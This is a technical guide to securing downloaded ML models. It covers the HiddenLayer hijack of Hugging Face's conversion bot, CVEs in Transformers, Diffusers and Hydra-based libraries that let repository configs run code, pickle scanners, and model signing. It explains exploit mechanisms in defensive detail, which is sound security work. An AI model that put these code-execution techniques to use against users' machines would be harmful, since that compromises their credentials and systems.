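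Hugging Face used the script in a public service that converted any repository's PyTorch file and proposed the result to the owner through an official account, SFconvertbot. In 2024, HiddenLayer's *Hijacking Safetensors Conversion on Hugging Face* showed how to attack this service with a malicious model. The command-line warning made no difference because the website ran the conversion without it.

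HiddenLayer first tested a harmless payload on its own copy of the service. The conversion failed because the payload made the old and new files differ in size by more than 1%, which causes the script to stop. The researchers then had the payload replace the size check with a harmless function that accepted the same arguments. With this change, the live service converted their malicious model and proposed the new file as usual.

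They also got the service to contact an outside server. The bot's access token was in the same container, so an attacker could have stolen it and posed as the bot to propose altered weights to any repository. On a replica, the researchers showed that injected code could stay in place and affect later users' conversions. They did not take the real token, but they questioned whether someone had already compromised the service. The bot had made 42,657 contributions, and repository owners including Google and Microsoft had accepted some of them.

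Hugging Face's *Convert weights to safetensors* recommends this service as the easiest way to convert weights. Hugging Face's *safetensors/convert* lists the service as running with an updated script, but doesn't show whether the update fixed the vulnerability. Model owners should compare any file from the bot with their own weights before accepting it.

In *The AI Odyssey*, Red Hat engineer Rahul Sharma advises opening old pickle files only in containers or virtual machines. The HiddenLayer case shows why this isolation isn't enough if the container also holds a valuable token.

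### The conversion, step by step

These steps are for a PyTorch checkpoint. If a safetensors copy from the original author exists, it is better to use that.

1. Download the checkpoint and record its hash, so that it is clear later which file the new one came from.

2. Set up a disposable virtual machine with the safetensors package and PyTorch 2.10.0 or later, which has the fix for CVE-2026-24747. Copy in the checkpoint and the model's code, if someone has reviewed it. Then disconnect the network and make sure that no tokens or shared folders are present.

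3. Inspect the archive and its opcodes as described for pickle files, then run this script:

```
import torch
from safetensors.torch import save_file

loaded = torch.load("model.pth", map_location="cpu", weights_only=True)
print("Top level:", list(loaded)[:20])

state = loaded.get("state_dict", loaded)
tensors = {name: value.detach().clone().contiguous()
           for name, value in state.items()
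           if isinstance(value, torch.Tensor)}
print("Left out:", [name for name in state if name not in tensors])

save_file(tensors, "model.safetensors")
```

4. Read the two printed lists. Some authors store the weights under a name such as "model" instead of "state_dict", and the script needs that name. Anything under "Left out" is not a tensor and won't be in the new file.

5. Run the checks below, copy only the new file out, and delete the virtual machine.

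The `clone` call gives each tensor its own block of memory. When a tensor is a small slice of a larger one, PyTorch would save the larger tensor's other values along with it, and cloning the slice leaves them out.

### Checking the converted model

Conversion shouldn't change a single number, so an exact comparison is possible. In the same session, run:

```
from safetensors.torch import load_file

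new = load_file("model.safetensors")
assert new.keys() == tensors.keys()
assert all(torch.equal(new[name], tensors[name]) for name in tensors)
```

The comparison fails if a tensor contains NaN, the value computers use for an undefined result, because NaN never equals itself. Safetensors allows NaN values, but they usually mean the original model is broken.

Comparing outputs can reveal mistakes that this test misses, such as a tensor that the script left out. It needs the model's code, here a function called `build_model`, and a fixed input `x`:

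```
model_a, model_b = build_model().eval(), build_model().eval()
model_a.load_state_dict(state)
model_b.load_state_dict(new)
with torch.no_grad():
    print((model_a(x) - model_b(x)).abs().max())
```

The result should be zero. The `eval` call turns off dropout, a training technique that randomly ignores parts of the model. `load_state_dict` raises an error if a name is missing. That check should stay on, because without it PyTorch would leave the missing weights at their random starting values. If the result isn't zero, running `model_a` twice on the same input will show whether its own outputs vary. Both copies should run on the same processor with the same number type, because both affect rounding.

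For a language model, comparing the scores that the original and converted versions give to each possible next token is a better check than comparing their text, because two models can write the same sentence even though their scores differ. A few dozen varied inputs are better than one, especially if some are as long as those in real use.

### What the new file leaves out

A PyTorch checkpoint can hold lists, dictionaries and custom Python objects, whereas a safetensors file can hold only a flat list of named tensors and some text. The script therefore drops the optimiser state, so a team that wants to resume training should keep a private copy of the original checkpoint. Custom objects, such as a list of category names or settings for preparing images, need to go into a JSON file. If an object contains behaviour as well as data, someone has to supply its source code.

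Shared tensors cause the most confusion. Some models use the same weights in two places, and PyTorch stores one copy under both names. In an example from Hugging Face's *Safetensors documentation*, this reduces a file from about 80 to 41 kilobytes. Safetensors doesn't support sharing, partly because TensorFlow has no equivalent. Sharing would also make it harder to load one tensor without the rest.

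The script above saves two full copies, which is simple but makes the file larger. Further training could also make the copies diverge unless the model's code links them again. If that code is available, the library's `save_model` and `load_model` functions are a better choice. `save_model` keeps one copy and records the dropped names in the metadata, though Hugging Face warns that this metadata isn't enough to restore the whole sharing structure.

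In *RuntimeError When Saving Phi 3.5 Vision Due to Shared Tensors*, a user of the Transformers library had this problem with a Microsoft model. The error message suggested saving with `safe_serialization=False`, and the user wasn't sure what that implied. This setting makes the library write a pickle file, which would defeat the purpose of the conversion.

### What to remove before publishing

Converting the weights doesn't remove other files from their folder. Training programs often leave files there that users don't need and that may reveal how or where the author trained the model.

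| Leftover | Where to look | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Local paths and user names | `config.json`, safetensors metadata, logs | Replace them with public names or delete them |
| Training configuration | `training_args.bin`, logs, scripts | Publish chosen settings in the README and delete the rest |
| Credentials | Scripts, notebooks, saved settings | Cancel the password or key, then delete it |
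| Training state | `optimizer.pt`, `scheduler.pt`, `rng_state.pth` | Keep it privately if training may resume |
| Old pickle weights | `.bin`, `.pt` and `.pth` files | Remove them once users can load the new file |

Leftover training state can also endanger other people. OSV's *CVE-2026-1839* (2026) describes how the Transformers training program loaded `rng_state.pth`, which stores the random number generator's state, without PyTorch's restriction. Resuming training from a malicious checkpoint folder could therefore run an attacker's code, even if the weights were in safetensors.

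The metadata inside a safetensors file is easy to overlook. In January 2026, Unit 42 noted that Hugging Face did not make this text easy to view. HackerNoon's *the wild west of hugging face*, a self-published scan of 2,500 models, found five with non-commercial licence terms in the header. The evidence is thin, but it suggests that text can remain there without users noticing. This command prints the metadata and the tensor names:

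```
python -c "from safetensors import safe_open; f = safe_open('model.safetensors', framework='pt'); print(f.metadata()); print(list(f.keys()))"
```

A text search of the whole release folder can find common paths and Hugging Face tokens:

```
grep -raoE '/home/[a-z]+|/Users/[A-Za-z]+|hf_[A-Za-z0-9]{30,}' release/
```

The search misses Windows paths, other companies' keys and anything inside a compressed file, so someone should still read each small file. Uploading the cleaned folder to a new repository is safest, because a hub keeps earlier versions of deleted files. The owner must cancel any password or key that has ever been public, even if the file containing it has been deleted.

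### Limits of the format

A valid safetensors file carries no proof of who made it. Anyone can write an author's name in the metadata or upload a copy under a similar account name. Users need a signature to check the source, or a hash from a trusted place to check that the file is unchanged.

The loader's checks can't detect altered weights either. Someone could change any of the million numbers in the example above, and the file would still be 2,000,088 bytes long and pass every check. The checks also don't test how the model behaves. If the author trained a backdoor into the original, a correct conversion preserves it, and the two models' outputs will match exactly.

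## Reviewing the code and configuration that come with the weights

Loading a model from a repository can run an attacker's code even if all the weights are in safetensors, because the loading library also reads other files, which can contain code or specify code to run.

### What a library reads during a load

Hugging Face publishes two widely used loading libraries. Transformers is mainly for language models, and Diffusers is for models that generate images, video or audio. In both, the user passes a repository's name to the function `from_pretrained`, which downloads the files and returns a working model.

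The Transformers library first reads config.json, which states the kind of model and its dimensions, such as the number of layers. For a well-known design, the library already contains the Python code and needs only these values. A model with a new design can come with its own Python files, and an `auto_map` entry in config.json names the class to use and the file that contains it. That file can also be in a different repository.

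The tokeniser has its own files. The main one, `tokenizer.json`, holds the vocabulary and the rules for splitting text. A second, `tokenizer_config.json`, holds settings and can include an `auto_map` entry, so a tokeniser may need custom Python even if the model doesn't. The chat template is either in `tokenizer_config.json` or in a separate file in the same directory.

A Diffusers model is a pipeline of several components. *FaceHugger* (Zaban and Shani, 2026), a report from the security company Zafran, gives the example of an image generator in which one component splits the prompt into tokens and another turns the model's numbers into a picture. The file model_index.json names the class for the pipeline and for each component, and each component has its own folder. The repository can supply custom Python for the whole pipeline or for a single component.

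### What trust_remote_code controls

The `trust_remote_code` setting controls whether the library may run Python from a repository. It is off by default. If a Diffusers repository needs a custom pipeline, loading stops with an error that includes a link to the Python file and instructions for turning the setting on. The user is supposed to read the code first.

The user can only allow all of a repository's code or none of it, and the setting doesn't tie the approval to the version the user read. Zaban and Shani found that Transformers could read the configuration from one version of a repository and then fetch the Python file from a newer one. The library prints a warning but still runs the new code. Hugging Face's security team has acknowledged the flaw.

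With the setting off, no code from a stranger should run at all. Researchers have found several ways around this in both libraries.

### CVE-2026-4372 in Transformers

A language model uses a calculation called attention to relate each part of a text to the others. Since March 2025, Transformers has been able to download faster versions of this calculation, called kernels, from Hugging Face's hub. Each kernel is a Python package, and importing it runs its code.

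Pluto Security's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in HuggingFace Transformers via Config Injection* explains how a model's configuration could trigger such a download. Transformers copied every field in config.json onto an object in memory, including fields that only the library should set. One of these, `_attn_implementation_internal`, selected the attention calculation. If its value looked like a repository name, the library downloaded the package from that repository and imported it without checking `trust_remote_code`. This worked with one extra line of configuration, even if the model's own repository contained no Python file.

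The developers had seen part of the danger. Their code replaced the public version of this field when reading a configuration and removed the internal version when writing one, but it left the internal version in place when reading.

According to Pluto Security, the flaw affects versions 4.56.0 to 5.2.x, and only if the optional `kernels` package is installed. OSV's *CVE-2026-4372* (2026) lists every version before 5.3.0 as affected. The narrower range is probably right, since Pluto Security traced the vulnerable code to a change that first appeared in 4.56.0. In either case, the fix is to upgrade to 5.3.0 or later.

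Pluto Security counts about 232 million downloads of vulnerable versions before the fix. That is a poor measure of how many people were exposed, because the `kernels` package had only about 1.7 million downloads in the same period, less than 1% as many. The company replies that `kernels` is common on GPU servers, which often hold valuable credentials. That gives the operators of such servers a good reason to check, but it doesn't make the 232 million figure a better measure of exposure.

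Version 5.3.0 ignores two internal fields in config.json. It also requires `trust_remote_code=True` for any kernel from outside Hugging Face's official kernel collection. Pluto Security would have preferred a list of permitted fields to a list of forbidden ones, and the repeated bypasses of Keras's `safe_mode` support that view.

Hugging Face released the fix on 4 March 2026, nine days after Pluto Security reported the flaw. But the release notes mentioned a security vulnerability only in passing, and the CVE record did not appear until 24 May, so teams that update only when a CVE appears had no prompt to install the fix for 81 days. Nearly three months after the fix, vulnerable versions still accounted for about 23% of weekly downloads.

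### Two related flaws in Transformers

OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2290* (2026) describes a more direct failure, CVE-2026-5241, in the code for LightGlue, a model that matches points between images. The config.json in a LightGlue repository could set `trust_remote_code`, and Transformers used that value when it loaded a second model inside the first, even if the user had set `trust_remote_code=False`. An attacker could therefore turn the setting on from the repository it was supposed to restrict. OSV gives 5.2.0 as the last affected version, while Checkmarx's *CVE-2026-5241* lists all versions before 5.5.0. It is safer to assume that all versions before 5.5.0 are affected.

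The other flaw, CVE-2026-80047, is milder. CERT/CC's *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk* (2026) reports that versions 4.49.0 to 5.8.1 saved a repository's custom text-generation code in a local cache before checking for consent. The library still did not run the code without consent. An investigator who finds a suspicious Python file in the cache therefore can't assume that anyone approved it or that it ran.

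### The three Diffusers flaws

Before version 0.38.0, Diffusers checked for custom code when downloading a repository and stopped if it found any that the user hadn't allowed. A later step examined the files on disk, decided again which code to use, and ran it without repeating the check. An attacker could therefore run code without the user's permission if the first check missed custom code that the later step found. The three CVEs describe different ways to do this.

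CVE-2026-44827 occurs when the user doesn't ask for a custom pipeline, which Python represents as `None`. The check correctly treated `None` as no custom pipeline, but the later step inserted it into a file name, looked for `None.py`, and ran that file if the repository had one. NVD's *CVE-2026-44827* notes that the configuration could look completely standard. Zaban and Shani found that the pipeline could also work normally afterwards, so the user would have no reason to be suspicious.

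In CVE-2026-45804, Diffusers downloaded the configuration in one request and the rest of the repository in another. Unless the user had specified a version, each request fetched the newest one available. If someone changed the repository between the requests, the check could examine a harmless configuration while the later step used a different one.

The gap was about 0.3 seconds in Zaban and Shani's report and 0.5 seconds in the advisory, OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2446* (2026). An attacker would struggle to hit a particular person this way, but one with permission to edit a popular repository might catch some of its users by changing it repeatedly. The attack fails if the user specifies an exact version, loads from a local folder or already has all the files.

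CVE-2026-44513 covers loads that avoided the check. OSV's *GHSA-98h9-4798-4q5v* (2026) lists three of them:

- A user could load a model from one repository and request a custom pipeline from another. Diffusers looked for the pipeline's code only in the first repository's file list, so it found nothing to block.
- If the model was in a local folder and the custom pipeline was on the hub, Diffusers skipped the download function and therefore the check inside it.
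- The same happened if the local folder itself contained custom code for a component.

Downloading a model and inspecting it before loading is a sensible precaution, but in the last case, on an old version of Diffusers, doing so also turned off the check.

The advisory's explanation fits all these flaws. It says that the check was in the download function and not at the point where Diffusers loads custom Python. Version 0.38.0 moved the check to a function that every such load has to pass through. Zaban and Shani instead trace all the flaws to the two separate requests. That explains CVE-2026-45804, but None.py would have worked even if nothing changed between the requests, and loading a local folder doesn't involve them.

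Hugging Face released that version on 30 April 2026, six weeks after Zaban and Shani's report. NVD published *CVE-2026-45804* (2026) on 15 July, so anyone who relied on NVD would have learned of the timing flaw eleven weeks after the fix.

### Metadata that selects functions

An attacker could exploit the NeMo, Uni2TS and FlexTok flaws without a Python file or a second repository. All three libraries passed their settings to a helper function from Hydra, a configuration library that Meta maintains. In a Hydra configuration, a field called `_target_` names the class to create, and other fields supply its settings. This lets researchers describe a complicated model as text, but `_target_` can also name an ordinary function.

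NeMo reads these settings from model_config.yaml, which is stored in an archive in NeMo's own format. Uni2TS reads them from config.json, and FlexTok reads them from either config.json or the metadata in a safetensors file. Unit 42 thinks the NeMo flaw had existed since at least 2020. It counted over 700 models in NeMo's format on Hugging Face in January 2026.

Hydra's developers responded with a warning in the documentation and a list of forbidden functions. Unit 42 found the list easy to evade because Hydra blocks only exact name matches, and Python often makes the same function available under several names. For example, if a trusted module imports Python's `os` module, the functions in `os` are also available under the trusted module's name.

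NeMo's developers allowed for this in their fix. The library first checks that the name begins with an approved package. It then imports the object and checks where it really comes from and whether it is the expected kind of class. The Uni2TS and FlexTok developers added lists of permitted targets.

TechRadar's *Python libraries used in top AI and ML tools hacked* gives severity scores of 7.8 for NeMo and 9.8 for Uni2TS. Both vulnerabilities work the same way, so the scores are a poor guide to which one to fix first.

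Other libraries may have the same fault. In October 2025, Unit 42 identified over a hundred Python libraries that models on Hugging Face use, and almost 50 of them used Hydra in some way. A reviewer needs to know whether the library passes settings from downloaded files to Hydra, and what names it accepts, because using Hydra isn't a flaw in itself.

### Evidence of exploitation

None of the people who discovered these flaws reports a real attack that used them. For the Diffusers timing flaw, CISA assessed in July 2026 that only a proof of concept existed, according to GCVE's *CVE-2026-45804*. OffSeq's vulnerability tracker entry, *CVE-2026-45804* (2026), still showed no evidence of exploitation on 27 November. This is only mildly reassuring, since a successful attack may leave few signs.

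Attackers have succeeded with simpler methods. Pluto Security describes Open-OSS/privacy-filter, a Hugging Face repository that recorded about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours. It contained a program that stole browser data, cryptocurrency wallets and SSH keys, but users had to start a script by hand to run it. *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, October 2026) reported that impostors had published many fake models on Hugging Face to mine cryptocurrency on users' machines. One of the most popular fakes contained no neural network at all.

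### A review procedure

Start by updating the loading library, because a review can't make up for a check that the library skips.

| Library | Version to use | Flaws it fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Transformers | Later than 5.8.1 | CVE-2026-4372, CVE-2026-5241, CVE-2026-80047 |
| Diffusers | 0.38.0 or later | CVE-2026-44513, CVE-2026-44827, CVE-2026-45804 |
| NeMo | 2.3.2 or later | CVE-2025-23304 |
| Uni2TS | Code from after 31 July 2025 | CVE-2026-22584 |
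| FlexTok | Code from after June 2025 | The Hydra flaw, for which Unit 42 gives no CVE number |

1. Pin one revision. Hugging Face gives every saved version of a repository a commit hash, a string of 40 characters that identifies exactly those files. A branch name such as "main" is not enough, because it can refer to different files tomorrow. This command downloads one version without loading it:

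```
hf download owner/model --revision COMMIT_HASH --local-dir reviewed
```

2. List every file with `find reviewed ! -type d`. A typical repository has weights, JSON configuration, tokeniser files and a README. Find out why any Python file, script, archive or compiled library is there. Pickle weights next to the safetensors files also need attention, since some programs may load them instead.

3. Read all the Python, including files in component folders. Model code mostly defines layers and does arithmetic on tensors. It rarely has a good reason to start other programs, contact a server, read files outside the model folder or decode long strings and execute them. If the repository is a copy of a known model, compare its code with the original developer's. If nobody on the team can judge the code, choose a different model or isolate this one.

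4. Check the configuration for fields that name code or other repositories. This script reads the JSON files without loading the model:

```
import json, pathlib, re

NAMES = ("auto_map", "custom_pipeline", "trust_remote_code")

def check(value, where):
    if isinstance(value, dict):
        for key, item in value.items():
            if key.startswith("_") or key in NAMES:
                print(where, "|", key, "=", item)
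            check(item, where)
    elif isinstance(value, list):
        for item in value:
            check(item, where)
    elif isinstance(value, str) and re.fullmatch(r"[^/\s]+/[^/\s]+", value):
        print(where, "| possible repository:", value)

for path in pathlib.Path("reviewed").rglob("*.json"):
    if path.name not in ("tokenizer.json", "vocab.json"):
        check(json.loads(path.read_text(encoding="utf-8")), path)
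```

Some of the output will be harmless. For example, `_name_or_path` usually records where a model came from, and `_diffusers_version` is a version number. In `model_index.json`, `_class_name` is normally a single name, and a list means the pipeline uses a Python file from the repository. That file is short enough to read in full. If a field points to another repository, that repository needs the same review, at its own commit hash.

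The script doesn't inspect NeMo archives or safetensors metadata. A reviewer can open a .nemo file with ordinary archive software and check that every `_target_` in its configuration names a model component.

5. Load the reviewed copy. Pass the folder's path to `from_pretrained` instead of the repository's name, and set the environment variable `HF_HUB_OFFLINE` to 1 so that Hugging Face's download library can't fetch anything else from the hub. Keep `trust_remote_code` off unless the model needs the Python from step 3. Making the folder read-only prevents accidental changes after the review.

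The table applies each step to the flaws above, assuming that the user still had a vulnerable version of the library.

| Step | What it would have caught | What it would have missed |
|---|---|---|
| Pin a revision | The Diffusers timing flaw; code that changes after approval in Transformers | Anything malicious in the pinned version; code from a second repository |
| List every file | None.py; custom component code in a local Diffusers folder; the script in Open-OSS/privacy-filter | CVE-2026-4372 and the Hydra flaws, which need no extra file |
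| Read the Python | Harmful code in None.py, a component file or a LightGlue repository | Kernels and pipelines in other repositories, unless the reviewer follows the reference; well-disguised code |
| Check the configuration | CVE-2026-4372; CVE-2026-5241; the Uni2TS flaw; the NeMo and FlexTok flaws if the reviewer opens the archive or metadata | None.py, which works with a normal configuration |
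| Load the reviewed copy offline | The Diffusers timing flaw; downloads of kernels or pipelines from a second repository | Harmful code or settings already in the folder |

The configuration check depends most on the reviewer's knowledge. Before Pluto Security published its report, few people would have recognised `_attn_implementation_internal` as dangerous, and the company thinks even a careful reader might have missed it. The script therefore prints every field that starts with an underscore and every value that looks like a repository name, not just the fields researchers have already reported, and someone still has to look up the unfamiliar ones.

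When the author publishes a new version, the reviewer can download it by its own hash into a second folder and run `diff -r reviewed new`. The command shows which files differ, so the reviewer can concentrate on changes to the code and configuration. The author should explain any new Python file or new reference to another repository before anyone loads the update.

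## Scanning, verifying and isolating a model before use

Reviewing a repository by hand takes skill and time, so most users rely on scanners, which look for signs of malicious content without loading the model. A signature can show who published the files and whether anyone has changed them since. Loading the model in an isolated environment limits the damage if both checks miss something.

### How scanners decide

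A typical pickle scanner reads the opcodes without executing them, collects the names of the functions and classes the file would import, and compares the names with a list. In the "hello" example, it would find only `builtins.print`.

Hugging Face scans uploads with Picklescan, which checks each import against lists of safe and dangerous names, and shows the results on the file's page. Protect AI's ModelScan uses lists of forbidden functions and also covers Keras HDF5 and TensorFlow SavedModel files. Fickling translates the pickle into Python, applies rules to that code and gives the file a severity rating.

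A function's name alone doesn't show what it is being used for. Python's `getattr`, which reads a named attribute of an object, is useful to attackers but also appears in the `training_args.bin` files that the Transformers library saves automatically. *SafePickle* (Ohayon, Gilkarov and Dubin, 2026) estimates that about 98% of the files scanners flag as unsafe on Hugging Face are harmless.

A list of permitted calls, such as the one PyTorch's `weights_only` setting uses, blocks every call not on it. This stops functions that nobody had thought to forbid, but it also blocks harmless models that need an unlisted function. A classifier learns from labelled examples how malicious and harmless files differ, instead of using a list.

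Some newer tools load the model in an isolated environment and record what it does. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) presents ModelShield, which traces each operating system request back to the model operation that caused it. The tool raises an alarm only when the requests form a harmful pattern, such as reading a login key and then sending data of a similar size to another machine. It can miss code that stays inactive during the test.

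Published studies have repeatedly produced malicious files that evade the scanners in current use.

### PickleBall's list for each library

PickleBall, a tool by Kellas and colleagues, generates a separate list of permitted functions and classes for each model class in a library. A harmless pickle needs only the functions and classes that rebuild the model. The library's source code largely determines which ones, so PickleBall can work them out before anyone opens the untrusted file.

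The analysis starts with the model's class and follows two rules:

- If the class has a `__reduce__` method, PickleBall permits the function that the method returns and queues the types of its arguments for analysis.
- Otherwise, it permits the class itself and queues its subclasses and the types of its attributes.

The process ends when the queue is empty. In an example from Kellas and colleagues, a `Model` class has one attribute, a `Tensor`, whose `__reduce__` method returns the function `read_weights_to_tensor`. The resulting policy allows a file to import `Model` and `read_weights_to_tensor`, but to call only `read_weights_to_tensor`. Nothing in the class leads to `os.system`, so the policy blocks a file from importing it.

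Separate lists of permitted imports and calls matter because the import lists can be long. The policy for Flair permits 1,186 imports but only 62 calls.

PickleBall then replaces Python's pickle module during the load. If a file contains an import outside the policy, the tool inserts a dummy object and continues loading. It raises an error only if something tries to use the dummy. This lets a model load when the missing item is just an old training record.

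Kellas and colleagues tested the tool on 252 benign models from 16 libraries and 84 malicious ones. They took 82 of the malicious files from earlier studies of Hugging Face and wrote the other two to get past scanners. A benign model counted as a success only if it loaded and gave the same result as it did under ordinary pickle. Ali and Case later ran picklescan and ModelShield on the same files.

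| Tool | Method | Malicious files caught or blocked (of 84) | Benign files accepted (of 252) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Forbidden list | 75 | 236 |
| picklescan | Lists of safe and dangerous names | 79 | 236 |
| ModelTracer | Watches the load | 44 | 252 |
| ModelShield | Watches the load and a prediction | 47 | 252 |
| PyTorch's weights-only loader | One permitted list | 84 | 157 |
| PickleBall | A permitted list for each model class | 84 | 201 |

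PickleBall loaded 79.8% of the benign models, against 62.3% for the weights-only loader. The gain came only from Flair, PyAnnote, YOLOv5 and YOLOv11, where PickleBall loaded 46 of the 95 models and the weights-only loader loaded none. For MeloTTS, PickleBall loaded six of the eight models, while the weights-only loader loaded them all. PickleBall is therefore most useful for the roughly 15% of pickle-only repositories that contain a model the weights-only loader rejects.

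Most of PickleBall's failures look fixable. Of the 51 benign models it blocked, 44 were YOLO models that refer to the same class by inconsistent names. It is also fast enough to be practical. Generating a policy, which is done once for each library version, took a median of 14 seconds, and enforcing it added 0.42 milliseconds to a typical load. However, the researchers had to edit the source code of five of the 16 libraries by hand before PickleBall could analyse them.

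PickleBall's perfect blocking rate is less impressive than it sounds. Ali and Case found that 23 of the 84 malicious files ran without doing harm (16 only printed text), four were broken and one contained no payload. This also explains much of ModelShield's low score. More importantly, nobody had written these files to defeat PickleBall. Kellas and colleagues acknowledge that someone might build an attack from functions PickleBall permits, though they know of none.

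### SafePickle's classifier

Ohayon and colleagues wanted a detector that works for any library without a policy. Their tool, SafePickle, counts how often each opcode appears in a file and divides by the total number of opcodes:

share of opcode i = count of opcode i / count of all opcodes

In the "hello" pickle, each of the six opcodes appears once, so each has a share of 1/6. A pickle that runs a shell command through the same six opcodes has the same shares, because SafePickle ignores function names and arguments. SafePickle can only detect a file whose overall structure is unusual.

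The researchers collected 648 benign and 79 malicious files from Hugging Face and labelled them by translating each pickle into Python. They then trained several classifiers. The best, a random forest, combines the votes of many decision trees and takes less than a millisecond per file.

They compare tools by F1, a score that combines the share of malicious files a tool catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. On their own data, the random forest scored 90.01% and the best existing scanner, Fickling, scored 62.75%, but the two figures don't seem comparable. The reported rates fit a test in which the forest caught 14 of 16 malicious files and cleared 126 of 130 harmless ones, which gives an F1 of about 82%. Averaging this with the F1 for recognising harmless files gives the published 90.01%, whereas the scanners' scores appear to cover malicious files only.

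The dataset may also favour SafePickle. Picklescan flagged every harmless file in it, but only about 7% of the harmless files in PickleBall's dataset.

In a harder test, Ohayon and colleagues trained SafePickle's random forest on this dataset and used it to classify PickleBall's files. It caught 93.0% of the malicious files but cleared only 60.8% of the harmless ones. They conclude that SafePickle does better than PickleBall, reporting an F1 of 81.22% against 76.09%, though picklescan scored higher than both, at 86.79%. But with the 82 malicious and 255 harmless files they list, SafePickle's detection and clearance rates would give an F1 of only about 59%, so its claimed advantage over PickleBall is doubtful.

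SafePickle's best result is on nine files that the researchers recreated from a study of scanner evasion. It detected all nine, while existing scanners missed or failed to read most of them. It also detected all five working malware samples, while picklescan and ModelScan each detected four. These sets are very small, and the researchers haven't tested SafePickle against attackers who deliberately alter the opcode counts.

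Critics say that PickleBall, which generates model-loading policies from a library's source code, may treat an attacker's functions as legitimate if the attacker has tampered with that code. They also say that its policies need regenerating whenever the library changes, and that users may add exceptions when harmless models won't load, until the policy protects very little. These are good reasons to generate policies only from a verified copy of a library and to review any exceptions.

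Other criticisms of PickleBall are weaker. Ohayon and colleagues write that it depends on verified benign models, but it generates policies from source code, and the benign models were used only to test it. They also give its running time as 14 seconds per file, but that is the time it takes to generate a policy, which is done only once.

### Disarming a malicious file

Content disarm and reconstruction treats every file as potentially malicious and builds a new one from the parts it accepts. Companies already use it for office documents and email attachments. *Zero-Trust Artificial Intelligence Model Security Based on Moving Target Defense* (2025) applies it to pickle and PyTorch files.

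Earlier restricted loaders check each function when a file imports it, and stop the whole load if the function is forbidden. The new loader waits until the REDUCE opcode, which calls the function, so it can base the check on the arguments too. If it blocks a call, it can sometimes continue loading and recover the harmless objects, which it then saves as a new pickle or safetensors file.

The researchers loaded 129 benign models successfully. They also tested 61 malicious files from *Models Are Codes* (2024), a study of malicious code on model hubs, and two from a security researcher's demonstration. They ran the files in a virtual machine and watched for signs of an attack. No attack succeeded, and the claimed 100% disarm rate is based on this result.

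The two older restricted loaders in the same test also blocked every attack. The researchers say that blocking depends purely on the policy, since a policy that forbids `eval` stops any file that calls it. The new loader's advantage was that it disarmed and loaded 19 of the 61 malicious files (9 of 26 plain pickles and 10 of 35 PyTorch files), while the older loaders recovered none. The test did not check whether the recovered models still gave correct answers.

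Disarming an infected checkpoint may help an organisation that has to save the work in it. Someone who has just downloaded an infected model from a stranger should delete it and find a clean copy.

### What a scan result means

Malicious models are rare, so even an accurate scanner will produce mostly false alarms. Düzgün's Malspark scan found 5 malicious repositories among 3,273,389. Suppose a scanner had caught all five and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest:

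```
harmless repositories       3,273,389 - 5      =  3,273,384
false alarms                3,273,384 x 0.01   =  about 32,700
real alarms                                       5
```

Only about one alarm in 6,500 would be real.

The 1% rate is realistic. The 51,700 models that Protect AI flagged make up about 1.3% of the more than four million it examined, according to The Next Web (2026). In the PickleBall test, ModelScan wrongly flagged 6.3% of the benign models.

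The number of malicious models is less certain, because Düzgün counted only GGUF files. Ali and Case scanned 105,000 models uploaded to Hugging Face between 25 March and 5 May 2026 and found 41 malicious ones, or about one in 2,600. One of these opened a reverse shell, and it had been online for three days and downloaded 108 times before ModelShield found it. At this higher rate, a scanner that wrongly flagged 1% of safe models would raise about 1,050 false alarms alongside 41 real ones, so about one alarm in 27 would be real.

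The right response to an alarm depends on who receives it. A hub can't delete 32,700 repositories to remove five harmful ones, so it needs people or a more precise tool to check the alarms. But a team that downloads 20 models a year would, at the same false-alarm rate, reject a harmless model only about once in five years, so it can simply choose a different model after any alarm. If no alternative exists, the team should find out why the file needs the function that the scanner flagged.

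Alerts based on what a model does are more convincing than alerts based on names. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026) describes a tool that monitored 88,789 PyTorch and Keras files from 40,162 repositories. The researchers inspected every file it flagged and confirmed that all were malicious, but this doesn't show how many malicious files the tool missed.

A clean scan is weaker evidence of safety than many users assume. Of the 41 malicious models that ModelShield found, picklescan detected 56% and ModelScan 29%. At picklescan's rate, a clean result would reduce the chance that a model is malicious by only a little more than half. Picklescan's detection rate was 94% on the PickleBall files, so it depends heavily on which files are scanned. The 41 models also exclude any malicious ones that ModelShield missed.

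Some files fail to scan. *DITTO* (2026), which evaluates another pickle scanner, reports these failures separately from clean results. Users should not treat a failed scan as clean either, even if a hub does, as Hugging Face did with the malicious Skops files it labelled "Safe".

### Hashes and signatures

Google (2025) describes model weights as "uninspectable", which makes tampering hard to notice. Comparing file hashes can reveal it. SHA-256, a common hashing method, gives a file of any size a 64-character hash. If a user's copy has the same hash as the publisher's, the files are identical for all practical purposes.

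The weak point of a hash check is where the user gets the hash. An attacker who can replace a model file on a hub can usually replace a hash in the README too. A signature solves this by tying the hash to a key or account the attacker doesn't control.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, publishes a standard called OpenSSF Model Signing. According to OpenSSF (2025), the signing tool hashes every file in the model's folder and lists the hashes in a manifest. It then signs the manifest and saves the result in a separate file, usually `model.sig`. The model files stay unchanged, so the method works with any format.

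To verify the model, the tool recalculates the hashes, compares them with the manifest and checks the signature. NVIDIA, which signs each version of its models this way, notes that the weights, configuration and tokeniser are verified together, which matters because many attacks leave the weights unchanged. For example, adding the malicious field behind CVE-2026-4372 to a signed config.json would make verification fail.

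Publishers can sign a model with their own key or use Sigstore, a free service they log in to with an existing account, such as Google or GitHub. Sigstore records each signing in a public log called Rekor. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains that anyone can check a signature against this log. Publishers can also use the log to notice signatures they didn't make.

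Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* announced version 1.0 of the signing tool. A check looks like this, with the capitals standing for details that the user fills in:

```
pip install model-signing
model_signing verify MODEL_FOLDER --signature model.sig \
  --identity EXPECTED_SIGNER --identity_provider PROVIDER_ADDRESS
```

The user must learn the expected signer from a source other than the repository, such as the developer's own website. IBM, for example, publishes the address used to sign its Granite models. Its verification instructions also exclude the .git folder and the .gitattributes file, which hold Git's own records and settings. The tool does not check excluded files, so the list of them should be short.

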